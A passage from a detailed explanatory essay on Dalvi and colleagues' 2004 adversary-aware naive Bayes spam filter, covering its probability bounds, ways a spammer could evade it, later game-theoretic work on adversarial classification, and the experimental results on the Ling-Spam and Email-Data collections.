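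The result of the second check depends on how the spammer counts his costs. Another message might have a gap of −0.20 and contain "thesis" and "seminar" but neither of the two stronger words. Without "thesis", its gap would be 0.60. If every word costs one unit, a spammer who adds the strongest words first would have chosen "meeting", so "thesis" is not in GV. If the cost is per character, "thesis" is the lowest-cost word that closes the gap, so it is in GV.

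Theorem 5.2 lets the filter use single changes to avoid most of the work of examining every combination from scratch. If the spammer would disguise an original message as x′, then x′ is also the lowest-cost disguise for a version of that message with only some of his changes made.

The proof goes by contradiction, and the example shows how. Adding both words costs 2. Suppose somebody has already added "meeting", at a cost of 1, and that the spammer could finish the job in some other way for 0.5 instead of paying 1 for "linguistics". Then he could have gone from the original to the half-finished message and on to this other disguise for 1.5 in total. By the triangle inequality, going there directly costs no more than 1.5. But the disguise that costs 2 was supposed to be the cheapest, so there can be no such shortcut. (The printed proof overlooks ties. Words of equal cost tie often, and the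 filter then has to break ties in the same way as the spammer.)

GV therefore contains every change that can be part of a disguise leading to x′, which is the paper's Corollary 5.3. If an original needs several changes to become x′ and all but any one of them are already made, the theorem implies that x′ is still the lowest-cost disguise of the partly changed message. The remaining change then passes the single-word check, so it is in GV.

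If the spammer can only add words, a message with 100 recognised words needs at most 100 runs of FindMCC. Each run is quick because removing a word leaves the message's score above the spam threshold by no more than the amount that word had lowered it. In the test where longer words carried a higher penalty, Dalvi and colleagues measured about 500 milliseconds per message for the spammer's calculation and less than 5 milliseconds for the filter's.

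### Two bounds on the sum

Undoing a combination of changes in GV doesn't always give an original that the spammer would have disguised as this message. Suppose there were a fifth good word, "syntax", which lowered the score by 2.4 and cost 1.5 to add. If an original lacked only "meeting" or only "linguistics", the spammer would still add the missing word, since that costs 1. But an original that lacked both would need a drop of 2.30, and the spammer could achieve that by adding "syntax" for 1.5 instead of the other two words for 2. The spammer would then turn that original into a different message, so the original would drop out of the sum.

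An exact sum would therefore mean checking every combination in GV. Theorem 5.4 gives a lower and an upper bound instead:

- The lower bound counts only the originals that differ from x′ by a single change in GV. Each of them is a real original, so the true sum cannot be smaller.
- The upper bound counts every combination of changes in GV, whether or not it leads to a real original. The true sum cannot be larger, because every real original is one of these combinations.

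If the spammer can only add words, and r_i is the ratio between the spam frequencies of word i being absent and present, the bounds are

lower bound = P(x′ | spam) × Σ r_i

upper bound = P(x′ | spam) × [(1 + r_1) × (1 + r_2) × … − 1]

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each combination of words, and subtracting 1 removes the combination with no changes. (The printed upper bound seems to omit the factor P(x′ | spam), which its proof requires.) The filter then adds the message's own probability if I(x′) is 1.

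In the example, the lower bound is 49 + 99 = 148, or 149 with the message itself. The upper bound is 50 × 100 − 1 = 4999, or 5000 with the message itself. The exact value equals the upper bound because every word costs the same. The spammer therefore adds the strongest words first, and every combination of words in GV leads back to a real original as long as he can afford to add them all. When costs are unequal, the exact value can be lower. With "syntax" in the vocabulary, it would be 149, the lower bound.

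The filter can safely block a message if the lower bound is high enough to justify blocking, and safely deliver it if even the upper bound is too low. If neither bound settles the decision, the filter can check all the combinations when GV is small. The authors note that when GV is large, the lower bound is large as well. They used only the lower bound in their experiments and report that it worked well.

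When the spammer can only add words, one word in GV is enough to block a message, provided that the word occurs in fewer than half of legitimate messages. If the word is "meeting", the plain filter would block the message without it, and the lower bound includes all the spam probability of that shorter version. Among legitimate messages, the version with "meeting" is rarer than the version without it. The corrected odds of spam are therefore higher than those of a message that the plain filter already blocks, so the lower bound gives the same verdict as the exact sum.

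The argument does not hold for synonyms, because the replacement may be more common in legitimate mail than the word it replaced. In that case, the choice of bound can change how the filter classifies the message.

### The verdict

With the corrected probability in hand, the filter compares expected utilities as before. Algorithm 3 in the paper first computes

S = share of spam × P_A(x′ | spam)

L = share of legitimate mail × P(x′ | legitimate)

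and then puts S and L in place of p and 1 − p in the two expected-utility sums that fix the plain filter's threshold. In the example, the lower bound adds ln 149 = 5.00 to the log odds and moves the gap to +4.80, compared with +8.32 for the exact sum. The filter blocks the message in both cases.

The printed algorithm appears to contain an error. The line for blocking multiplies L by U(deliver, spam), the utility of letting spam through, when it should use the utility of blocking legitimate mail. With the paper's numbers, the printed version would block any message more likely to be spam than not, whether the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 10 or 1000. But in the paper's tests, the adversary-aware filter missed more spam as the penalty rose, just as the plain filter did on unaltered mail, so the authors probably ran the correct formula and misprinted it.

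For a spammer who can only add words, and good words that occur in fewer than half of legitimate messages, the whole correction comes down to four cases:

| Plain filter's verdict | Further condition | Probability given spam becomes | Adversary-aware filter's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deliver | GV is empty | the message's own | deliver |
| deliver | GV has at least one word | its own plus that of the disguised originals | block |
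| block | the spammer could afford a disguise | zero | deliver |
| block | the spammer could not afford one | the message's own | block |

The two filters disagree only in the middle two rows.

### Legitimate mail with the same words

Suppose a member of the linguistics list announces a paid summer course, and the announcement contains the same recognised words as the disguised spam. The plain filter gives it a gap of −0.20 and delivers it, while the adversary-aware filter gives it a gap of +8.32, the same as the spam, and blocks it.

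This can happen only to messages close enough to the threshold that removing one good word pushes them over it. The strongest good word in the example has a drop of 1.3, so the message's log odds must lie between 0.4 and 1.7, a spam probability of 60% to 85% under the plain filter. A stronger good word, with a drop of 2.5, would widen the range to start at about 31%. Most legitimate mail should score well below that, but newsletters, job offers and conference announcements with fees may not.

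To be blocked by mistake, a legitimate message must also contain words that the spammer would have chosen. If every word costs the same to add, the message must include the strongest good word in the filter's vocabulary, because the spammer would always add that one first. An announcement with the same score that contained "thesis" and "seminar" instead would get through. If the cost depends on the number of characters, "thesis" is in GV and the filter blocks the announcement. The designer's guess about the spammer's costs therefore also affects which legitimate messages are blocked. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests on linguistics mail, the filter blocked no legitimate messages in this way when the spammer added words.

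A cruder correction would be to lower the blocking threshold for all mail. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) derives such a correction for settings where everyone who faces the classifier may alter their features. The boundary shifts by the gain from a favourable verdict times the highest available ratio of a feature's weight to the cost of changing it. In the spam example that would be 20 × 1.3 = 26, and the filter would block practically all mail. Such a shift suits settings where honest people also adjust, but legitimate senders don't adjust their mail to the filter, so the 2004 method has good reason to single out particular messages.

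The collision matters most if spammers are not really disguising their mail. The plain odds of 4.5 to 1 would then be correct, and a filter with a penalty of 10 should deliver the announcement. To allow for uncertainty about the spammer's behavior, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, keep the sum over originals but weight each one by the estimated probability that the spammer would turn it into the received message. They estimate this probability by drawing the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs about the filter at random many times and counting how often his best move produces that message. With complete information about the spammer, every weight would be 1 or 0, which gives the 2004 formula. They also replace the full list of originals with a random sample. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting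 Classifiers From Attacks*, likewise sample likely originals by simulating the attacker's decision problem.

In the example, the filter would still block the message if the weights were tiny. If a fraction q of spammers disguise their mail in the predicted way and the rest send it as written, the correction factor is 1 + 4999q. The filter blocks the message if this factor exceeds e^0.20, or 1.22, which requires a q of only about 1 in 22,600. With the lower bound, 1 in 670 is enough.

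These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption, under which only one undisguised spam message in 5,000 contains both "meeting" and "linguistics". Spam that advertises academic conferences would often contain both. The two words would then be weaker evidence of a disguise than the filter calculates, and genuine conference announcements would be the messages most likely to be wrongly marked as spam.

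## What a spammer who knows of the correction would do

The adversary-aware filter is the right response to a spammer who believes he still faces the plain filter. If he learns that the filter has changed, he has reason to change his mail again. Dalvi and colleagues left that move to later work, but their equations imply two ways past the corrected filter. The spammer can send his message without any disguise, or he can add more good words than he would need to get past the plain filter. Both results come from applying Equation 10 and Lemma 5.1 of the 2004 paper to the example message, not from a published critique.

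### Sending the message as written

Equation 10 gives a message's corrected probability under spam, which is zero if the plain filter would block the message and the spammer would have gained by disguising it. The adversary-aware filter therefore delivers the example message in its original form, with its gap of 2.30. The spammer saves the cost of the two words and gains 20, compared with 18 against the plain filter.

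This fails only when the gap is too large for the good words to close. In the example, the four good words lower the score by at most 4.0, so the filter still blocks a message with a gap above 4.0.

The paper's error counts show how much spam could get through this way. In its linguistics collection, with a penalty of 10, the plain filter caught 387 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, and none once the spammer could add up to 20 words. All 387 could therefore be disguised within that limit, and the adversary-aware filter would deliver them if they arrived unaltered. It missed 93 of the other 94, which needed no disguise. A spammer who altered nothing would get 480 of the 481 messages through, and the total is also 480 at the two higher penalties. These totals assume that the adversary-aware filter caught every disguised message in the test, as the method implies. They have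 to be inferred because the paper's table of errors has no row for that filter on unaltered spam.

A designer can close this hole by blocking a message whenever either filter would block it. This would again block the legitimate mail that the correction had let through, which in this collection was two messages out of 2,412 at a penalty of 10 and one at each higher penalty. The change seems well worth making, but it departs from the theory, since it guards against a move that the spammer never makes under Assumption 3.

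### Adding more words than necessary

The correction does nothing against a spammer who pushes the gap so far below zero that no single word's removal would bring it back above. By Lemma 5.1, GV contains only words whose removal would make the plain filter block the message, so in this case GV is empty and the verdict is the same as the plain filter's.

In the example, adding all four good words has this effect, lowering the log odds to 0 and the gap to −1.70. Removing "meeting", the strongest of them, leaves a gap of −0.40, and removing any other word leaves it lower. The adversary-aware filter treats the message as untouched, because a spammer who believed in the plain filter would have stopped after two words. The spammer who knows of the correction pays 4 and ends up 16 ahead. In general, he has to push the gap below zero by at least as much as the strongest good word in the message lowers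 it, counting any good words that were there from the start.

Adding that margin probably takes little effort in practice. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained a naive Bayes filter on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. They rescaled its weights so that the median blocked spam message lay exactly 1 above the threshold. The strongest good word then had a weight of −0.13. A spammer would therefore have to lower that message's score by at most 13% more to overshoot the threshold than to just pass.

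If every word costs the same, he can do better by leaving out the strongest word. Adding "linguistics", "thesis" and "seminar" brings the gap to −0.40. Removing any one of the three would make the plain filter block the message, so all three pass the check in Lemma 5.1. But a spammer facing the shortened message would have added "meeting", the strongest word available, so none of the three is in GV. The filter delivers the message, at a cost of 3 to the spammer. (If the filter also counted disguises that tie for the lowest cost, it would catch this version, at the price of suspecting more legitimate mail. It would still miss the version with all four words.)

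| Words the spammer adds | Cost | Gap | Plain filter | Adversary-aware filter | His net gain against the adversary-aware filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 2.30 | block | deliver | 20 |
| meeting, linguistics | 2 | −0.20 | deliver | block | −2 |
| linguistics, thesis, seminar | 3 | −0.40 | deliver | deliver | 17 |
| all four | 4 | −1.70 | deliver | deliver | 16 |

Of these four versions, the correction stops only the one that the method predicts. Lowering the threshold enough to stop the last one would be unattractive, because the filter would then block even mail that is as likely to be spam as not. With a penalty of 10, it should block mail only when the odds of spam are at least 5.5 to 1.

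How much this matters depends partly on how many mailboxes use the corrected filter. A spammer sends the same text to many filters, and if only a few of them apply the correction, he has no reason to adjust his disguise for them. Assumption 2, that he believes he is facing the plain filter, is then nearly true. But a spammer can also beat the correction without having heard of it, either by sending his message unaltered out of laziness or by adding a few spare words to be safe because he doesn't know each filter's threshold.

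### The critics and the authors' defence

Later researchers objected to the same assumption in more general terms. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton wrote in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* that the 2004 method simplifies the problem, because its spammer reacts to naive Bayes and not to the proposed adaptive filter. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), described the method as the first two steps of a longer sequence in which each player keeps responding to the other. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), also noted that each player can adapt only once.

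Dalvi and colleagues' list of future work begins with finding the spammer's best strategy against the adversary-aware filter, then the filter's best reply, and so on indefinitely. They described how far analysis could go as "a key open question". They also simulated repeated play, but their spammer kept modelling each new filter as naive Bayes.

They gave two reasons for not looking for an equilibrium instead. The first was that an equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered "highly unrealistic" for spam, and standard game theory gives no guidance when he doesn't. The second was that computing an equilibrium is intractable.

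The first reason fits poorly with the method, which also relies on optimal play. Assumption 3 has the spammer choose the best possible disguise, though against an older filter. If he doesn't disguise his spam, the corrected filter delivers spam that the plain filter would have caught.

### What an equilibrium is

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing his own strategy alone. Suppose the designer can install either the plain filter or the adversary-aware one, and the spammer can either send the example message unaltered or add "meeting" and "linguistics". Leaving legitimate mail aside, the spammer's net gains are:

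| | Plain filter | Adversary-aware filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends it unaltered | 0 | 20 |
| Adds two words | 18 | −2 |

No cell of this table is stable. The spammer adds the words when the designer uses the plain filter, so the designer switches to the adversary-aware filter. The spammer then stops adding them, and the designer switches back to the plain filter.

An equilibrium exists only if both players choose at random. If the designer runs the adversary-aware filter 45% of the time, the spammer expects to gain 9 whether or not he disguises his messages, since 0.45 × 20 = 9 and 0.55 × 18 − 0.45 × 2 = 9. If the spammer disguises half of his messages, the designer expects the same result from either filter. Neither can then do better by changing only his own strategy, and half of the spam gets through.

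That equilibrium holds only if the spammer has no other options. If he adds "linguistics", "thesis" and "seminar", he gains 17 against either filter, and the same against the patched filter, which blocks whatever either one blocks. To stop him, the designer needs more filters to choose from.

### Theorem 2.1 and the cost of solving the full game

Dalvi and colleagues proved that their game always has a Nash equilibrium if every change from one message to another either costs the spammer one unit or is impossible (Theorem 2.1). The time needed to find an equilibrium is polynomial in the number of possible messages. They left out the proof for lack of space.

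The theorem is of little use for mail because both players would need to know the exact probability of every possible message, and a vocabulary of only 30 words allows more than a billion. Its cost model also differs from the one in the paper's spam tests, where adding ten words costs ten units.

They estimated that solving the general game would take time triply exponential in the number of features. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages. A filter assigns "block" or "deliver" to each message, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters. In the worst case, the best general algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium take time exponential in the number of strategies. With three features, there are 8 messages and 256 filters, and 2 to the power 256 is a 78-digit number.

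"Adversarial Classification" also considers correlated equilibria, a looser notion in which both players follow recommendations drawn from a shared random source. Computing one takes time polynomial in the number of strategies, but that number is doubly exponential.

These figures apply to a search that treats every possible filter as a separate strategy and uses no other information about the problem. Later researchers made the game solvable by restricting the filters, the disguises or the players' goals, but each restriction left out something that matters in spam filtering.

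### Letting the spammer foresee the filter's reply

Kantarcioglu and colleagues kept the 2004 game's order of play, in which the filter moves second, but assumed that the spammer anticipates its response. He chooses a way of transforming his mail, knowing that the filter will observe it and respond with the classifier that has the lowest expected cost. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game, with the spammer as leader. Kantarcioglu and colleagues proved that once the players reach the game's equilibrium, neither has a reason to change strategy, even if the game goes on for a finite number of further rounds.

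They had no formula for the spammer's best transformation, so they estimated the gain from each candidate by random sampling and searched for the best one with simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. They tested on simulated items rather than email. Each item had six numerical attributes, and each class followed a bell-shaped distribution.

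Each undetected item brought the adversary a profit of 1, less an amount proportional to how far he had altered it. The table shows his average gain per item:

| Cost of blocking a good item, relative to missing a bad one | No alteration | Alteration is free | Alteration reduces profit at a rate of 0.2 | Alteration reduces profit at a rate of 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
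| 2 | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

When altering bad items carried no penalty and false positives were weighted ten times as heavily as misses, 98% of the bad items got through. A modest penalty for altering them removed nearly all the benefit, and the adversary did best by changing almost nothing. The authors concluded that a designer should compare features by how well they perform at equilibrium, which favours features that are hard to fake. Words are easy to add, so by this reasoning a filter that relies on words alone is weak however well it corrects its scores. The experiment supports this only loosely, because the search covered a limited set of linear transformations of six numbers.

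### Simultaneous moves

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, assumed that the filter and the spammer each choose without seeing the other's move. They looked for conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the filter may prepare for one while the spammer plays another, and both may then do arbitrarily badly.

In 2010 the mathematician Christian Kanzow found a flaw in Brückner and Scheffer's proof, and the three published a corrected theorem in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2011). For their filter based on logistic regression, which like naive Bayes adds up a weight for each feature, the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if all messages count equally and the product of two numbers is at least 1. The first number sets the spammer's penalty for changing his original messages,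 and the second sets how strongly training keeps the filter's weights near zero.

They checked this on real mail, including 169,612 messages that an email provider collected between 2007 and 2010. When the condition held, runs from random starting points always reached the same solution. This was still true when the product fell short by a factor of up to four. With larger shortfalls, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

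The trade-off is a less realistic spammer. The model treats each message as a point in a continuous space that he can shift by any amount in any direction, as if he could add a sixth of the word "linguistics". The filter's designer also needs a value for the spammer's costs, which past mail did not supply. Brückner and colleagues found that the value they assumed hardly affected the filter's score on newer, held-out messages, so they fixed it at a level that generally worked well. They also could not be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium, and for one set of tests they simulated spammers who do.

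### Filters that commit first

In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer turned to a game in which the designer chooses a filter and the spammer responds after seeing it, and they tested this approach on spam filtering. This order of moves fits a spammer who knows of the correction, because he reacts to whatever filter the designer installs. Brückner and colleagues thought it was usually too pessimistic to assume that the spammer sees the filter, because email providers do not publish full descriptions of their defences.

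Li and Vorobeychik solved the leader-follower game for yes-or-no features, the kind that Dalvi and colleagues had used for words. They treat each spam message in the training mail as a separate attacker who would ideally send exactly that message. He makes the cheapest change that gets it through, or leaves it alone if that would exceed his budget. The filter has to be linear, meaning that it adds up weights, and the method finds its weights as follows:

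1. Start with a small random list of possible disguises and choose the best weights on the assumption that attackers can use only those.
2. Compute each attacker's best disguise against these weights and add it to the list.
3. Choose new weights for the longer list, and stop when no new disguise appears.

Step 1 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem where some variables must be whole numbers. The authors call the method the first to compute an optimal filter for two broad types of attacker on such features. In their experiments it clearly outperformed an ordinary support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's leader-follower filter. But even with the attackers grouped into 100 clusters, it can handle only dozens of features. Their data sets include the linguistics collection from 2004, but they do not list the 2004 filter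 among the competitors.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, use an approximate method to handle more words. They train any ordinary classifier, compute a disguise for every spam message in the training mail, add the disguises to that mail, and train again. They repeat this until no new disguise appears, which took 5 to 20 rounds in practice.

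They proved that the loss on the final training mail is an upper bound on the lowest loss that any filter could achieve against such attackers. When the procedure stops, the training mail already contains the best disguise of every spam message against the final filter. The training loss therefore includes the loss that the attackers would cause, plus the losses on the other versions, which cannot be negative. The proof requires a method that always finds the best disguise. For most filters they had only a search that changes one feature at a time, so they also proved a weaker version that holds with high probability.

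Retraining avoids the failure on unaltered spam because the original messages stay in the training mail alongside their disguises, whereas the 2004 correction removes the originals' probability altogether. Retraining also covers later disguises, so if the spammer adds a third word to beat the new filter, the next round trains on that message too. Some evasions may still be practical for the spammer in the end, but the filter will have trained on all of them.

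On the Enron collection, a large archive of company email, Li and colleagues found that with 30 features, retraining worked nearly as well as the exact method and was much faster. With 2,000 features, it made logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks and naive Bayes far more robust. When nobody altered the test data, retraining was never significantly worse than ordinary training, though that comparison used images of handwritten digits, not email. The attacks are simulated, and the results appear as graphs, without a table of error rates.

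One of their tests compared computed attacks with the attempts of people who, in an earlier experiment, had rewritten ten spam and phishing emails to try to get them past a filter. The people did much less damage, and the authors inferred that computed attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. That supports the 2004 authors' doubts that real opponents play optimally, but it gives less support to the 2004 filter, which handles a suboptimal spammer badly. Retraining on a model of what people actually did, by contrast, made the tested filter more robust.

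### A solvable game with all possible filters

Dritsoula and colleagues allowed the defender to use any possible filter. They proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only threshold rules, which rank the possible attacks by their value to the attacker and block everything above some level. With 8 possible messages, that leaves 9 rules instead of 256. At equilibrium the defender usually has to pick the level at random, because an attacker who knew it would stay just below it. The attacker imitates normal behaviour, but uses only the patterns most valuable to him.

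For word-based filters, the number of rules is still one more than the number of possible messages, which doubles with each extra word. A more basic problem is that the attacker in this model keeps his reward even when the defender detects him, and then incurs a fixed penalty. That fits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but the paper acknowledges that it does not fit spam, because a spammer earns nothing from a message the user never sees.

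### Strategic classification since then

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features, at a cost, once they know the rule. It now also usually starts from the leader-follower game in which the classifier moves first. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, with its large threshold shift, belongs to this field, whose subjects include honest people trying to qualify for something as well as cheats.

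*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) describes the leader-follower equilibrium as the natural solution for security problems, because attackers are assumed to see both the situation and the defender's strategy. In its example, a game ranger commits to a patrol plan based on predicted elephant locations, while the poachers know the actual locations.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) places such games in a wider class of problems in which using a model changes the data it is later applied to. The filter's weights are the leader's action, and the mail that spammers send in response is the follower's. The 2004 method predicts the mail that spammers will send in response to the plain filter and then installs a different filter, without predicting how they will respond to that one.

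These models still need an assumption about what the follower can see. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), which applies leader-follower games to spearphishing (fraudulent mail aimed at a particular person), notes that in practice a follower more often sees a single action than the leader's whole strategy. Similarly, a spammer can find out whether a given message arrived, but he has to infer the filter's weights, and whether it applies a correction, from many of these observations.

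## The authors' tests on two email collections

Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter against a simulated spammer. The program had access to the plain filter's weights and computed the easiest disguise for each spam message, but it did nothing else that a real spammer might try. The tests therefore show only that the adversary-aware filter recovers very well from the attack its designers had in mind.

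### The mail

The larger of the two collections, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues describe how they built it in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000). Publishing anyone's inbox would have exposed private mail, so they took the legitimate messages from the archives of Linguist, a moderated mailing list about linguistics, and added spam that Androutsopoulos had received. They removed attachments and formatting tags, and dropped repeats of a spam message that arrived on the same day. Spam makes up 16.6% of the collection, close to its share of their own mail.

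The second collection, Email-Data, has 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones. All the legitimate mail concerns either conferences (370 messages) or jobs (272).

Dalvi and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation on each collection. They divided it into ten parts, trained a filter on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested once. Every message was therefore classified by a filter that had not trained on it.

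The plain filter was a fair baseline. With penalties of 10, 100 and 1000 for blocking a legitimate message, it blocked a message only if the odds of spam exceeded 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5 to 1, and it caught 80%, 74% and 66% of the unaltered spam in Ling-Spam. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues ran their own naive Bayes filter on the same collection. With thresholds of 1, 9 and 999 to 1, it caught 82%, 78% and 64%. The 2004 thresholds and results both fall between these earlier ones.

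### Three ways to alter a message

In all three scenarios the simulated spammer gained 20 from each message that got through, but the changes open to him differed:

- **Adding words.** He can add any word that the message lacks, at a cost of one unit each, up to 20 words. He cannot remove anything, because the authors assume that the original text is what he wants to say.
- **Adding words priced by length.** Each added character costs 0.1, which allows up to 200 characters. This corresponds to a spammer who pays for every bit he transmits and wants to keep his messages short.
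- **Swapping synonyms.** He can replace a word with one of its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Each replacement costs one unit, and he can make up to 20. He might advertise a cheap product this way without using "free" or "sale".

The synonym scenario also uses a different version of naive Bayes. In the first two scenarios, the filter records only whether a word is present. Here it treats a message as a series of positions, each holding one word, and scores every position. A word that appears five times counts five times, and the spammer has to replace every occurrence to remove it.

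### Errors on Ling-Spam

The first number in each cell is how many of the 481 spam messages the filter missed, and the second is how many of the 2,412 legitimate messages it blocked.

| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Plain, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
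| Plain, words priced by length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, words priced by length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Plain, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

When spammers add words to their messages, the plain filter catches no spam. At a penalty of 10, it blocks only two of the 2,893 messages, both legitimate. The adversary-aware filter returns the number of missed spam messages to its level before the attack and blocks no legitimate mail.

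The new filter even catches one more spam message than the plain filter caught on unaltered mail. The spammer left that message unaltered because it needed no disguise. The new filter presumably wrongly classified it as disguised spam, as it would a legitimate message with the same words.

When the spammer's cost is counted per character, four messages cost too much to disguise. The plain filter still blocks those four and, judging by the totals, the adversary-aware filter does too.

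Synonyms make a weaker attack, presumably because many words have no synonym that looks more innocent. The plain filter still catches 73 spam messages at a penalty of 10. But the defence is weaker too: the adversary-aware filter misses 164 spam messages, compared with 93 when the spammer adds words. Dalvi and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that a synonym such as "complimentary" may be much more common in legitimate mail than the word it replaced, so the evidence of a disguise is too weak to justify blocking. Using the lower bound on the corrected probability may also have let some spam through.

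The 94 missed messages may not be the right baseline for the synonym test, because the paper reports only one set of errors on unaltered mail and the synonym scenario scores text differently from the other two.

### What one blocked message does to the score

The paper's charts show average utility, the filter's gain or loss per message, with a maximum of 1. The averages for Ling-Spam follow from the error counts. A correct verdict earns 1, so missing a spam message costs 2 relative to catching it, and blocking a legitimate message costs 1 plus the penalty relative to delivering it:

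average utility = 1 − [2 × spam missed + (1 + penalty) × legitimate mail blocked] ÷ 2893

For the plain filter on unaltered mail at a penalty of 10, the score is 1 − (188 + 22) ÷ 2893, or 0.927. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the score from delivering everything, which the paper does not include.

| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
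| Plain, no attack | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.540 |
| Plain, added words | 0.660 | 0.633 | 0.321 |
| Adversary-aware, added words | 0.936 | 0.915 | 0.887 |
| Plain, synonyms | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.368 |
| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.842 |
| No filter | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At a penalty of 10, the attack lowers the plain filter's score from 0.927 to 0.660, slightly below the score for having no filter. The adversary-aware filter raises the score under attack to 0.936, almost entirely by catching 388 more spam messages.

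With a penalty of 1000 for blocking a legitimate message, the adversary-aware filter scores 0.887 under attack, while the plain filter scores 0.540 on unaltered mail. Over 2,893 messages, the difference comes to 1,003 points. One legitimate message, which the plain filter blocks and the adversary-aware filter delivers, accounts for 1,001 of them, and one extra spam message caught accounts for the other two. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the attack made filtering easier. When both filters are under attack, the plain filter scores 0.321 and the gap is 1,635 points. The same legitimate message accounts for 1,001 of these, more than the 317 additional spam messages caught.

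Androutsopoulos and colleagues, who built Ling-Spam, had already run into this problem. They compared their naive Bayes filter with no filter, weighting a blocked legitimate message 999 times as heavily as a missed spam. The filter did better only when it used 300 words, the one setting at which it blocked no legitimate mail. They concluded that such a filter was not viable if it deleted what it blocked. At a penalty of 1000, the plain filter of 2004 also does worse than no filter, scoring 0.540 against 0.667 even before any spammer attacks it. A designer who took that penalty seriously would not have used it.

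In the simulation, the adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate mail partly because the program never sent spam unaltered when disguising it would have been worthwhile. If a designer guards against unaltered spam by blocking whatever either filter blocks, the combined filter will block some legitimate mail. When the spammer adds words, it would score 0.928 at a penalty of 10, almost the same as before, and 0.541 at a penalty of 1000.

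If the adversary-aware filter wrongly blocked an average of one legitimate message in 800, it would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none in a sample of 2,412. Three blocked messages would have lowered its score at the highest penalty from 0.887 to −0.15. Dalvi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Cormack writes that most spam-filtering experiments until shortly before his 2008 review reported neither confidence intervals nor significance tests, which substantially reduced their value. The recovery in caught spam is far too large to be luck, but the sample gives little evidence of how often the filter would block legitimate mail.

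### Results on the second collection

The paper shows its Email-Data results only as bar charts. The plain filter's average utility falls below zero under attack. The authors attribute this to the larger share of spam, which is consistent with the arithmetic. A filter that lets every message through scores (642 − 789) ÷ 1431, or −0.10, on Email-Data, but the same filter scores +0.667 on Ling-Spam. Average utilities from the two collections are therefore hard to compare.

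Email-Data should be the harder test for the correction, since conference and job announcements are the kind of legitimate mail it is most likely to block. The authors write that the adversary-aware filter caught a large percentage of the spam in every scenario and that its accuracy on legitimate mail was "quite high", but they give no counts, even though one blocked message can change the score greatly.

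They also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to imitate changes in mail that have nothing to do with the filter. They ignored the frequency of spam in this test because it differs so much between the collections. A naive Bayes filter's starting value would be −1.61 on Ling-Spam and +0.21 on Email-Data. The results were only marginally worse than after training on Email-Data, which they took as a sign of robustness.

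That is encouraging, but the two collections have much in common. The Linguist list also carries job postings, and both sets of legitimate mail come largely from academic life. Moving from a linguistics list to a company's sales department would be a harder test.

### Running times

The filter and the spammer each needed less than 5 milliseconds per message when the spammer either added words, with the same penalty for each, or replaced words with synonyms. Each word has only a few synonyms the spammer can use.

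The spammer's calculation slowed to 500 milliseconds only when the penalty for changing a message depended on length, and messages with log odds above 50 took longest. The filter stayed fast because pruning left it very few possible originals to check, and their log odds were small. The spammer therefore has to do the slow calculation, while the filter's designer needs to run it only in tests.

### Fifteen rounds without a settled outcome

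In one further experiment, on Ling-Spam with added words, Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for about fifteen rounds. A spammer who fully understood the corrected filter would have been too hard to compute, so theirs always treats the filter as a naive Bayes filter. Each round goes as follows:

1. The spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the previous round's mail, labelled with the verdicts that the real filter gave. (In the first round he uses the original plain filter.)
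2. He computes the cheapest disguises against this model, starting again from the original, unaltered test messages.
3. The filter applies its correction, using the same naive Bayes model as its starting point, and sorts the disguised mail.
4. The new verdicts become the labels for the next model.

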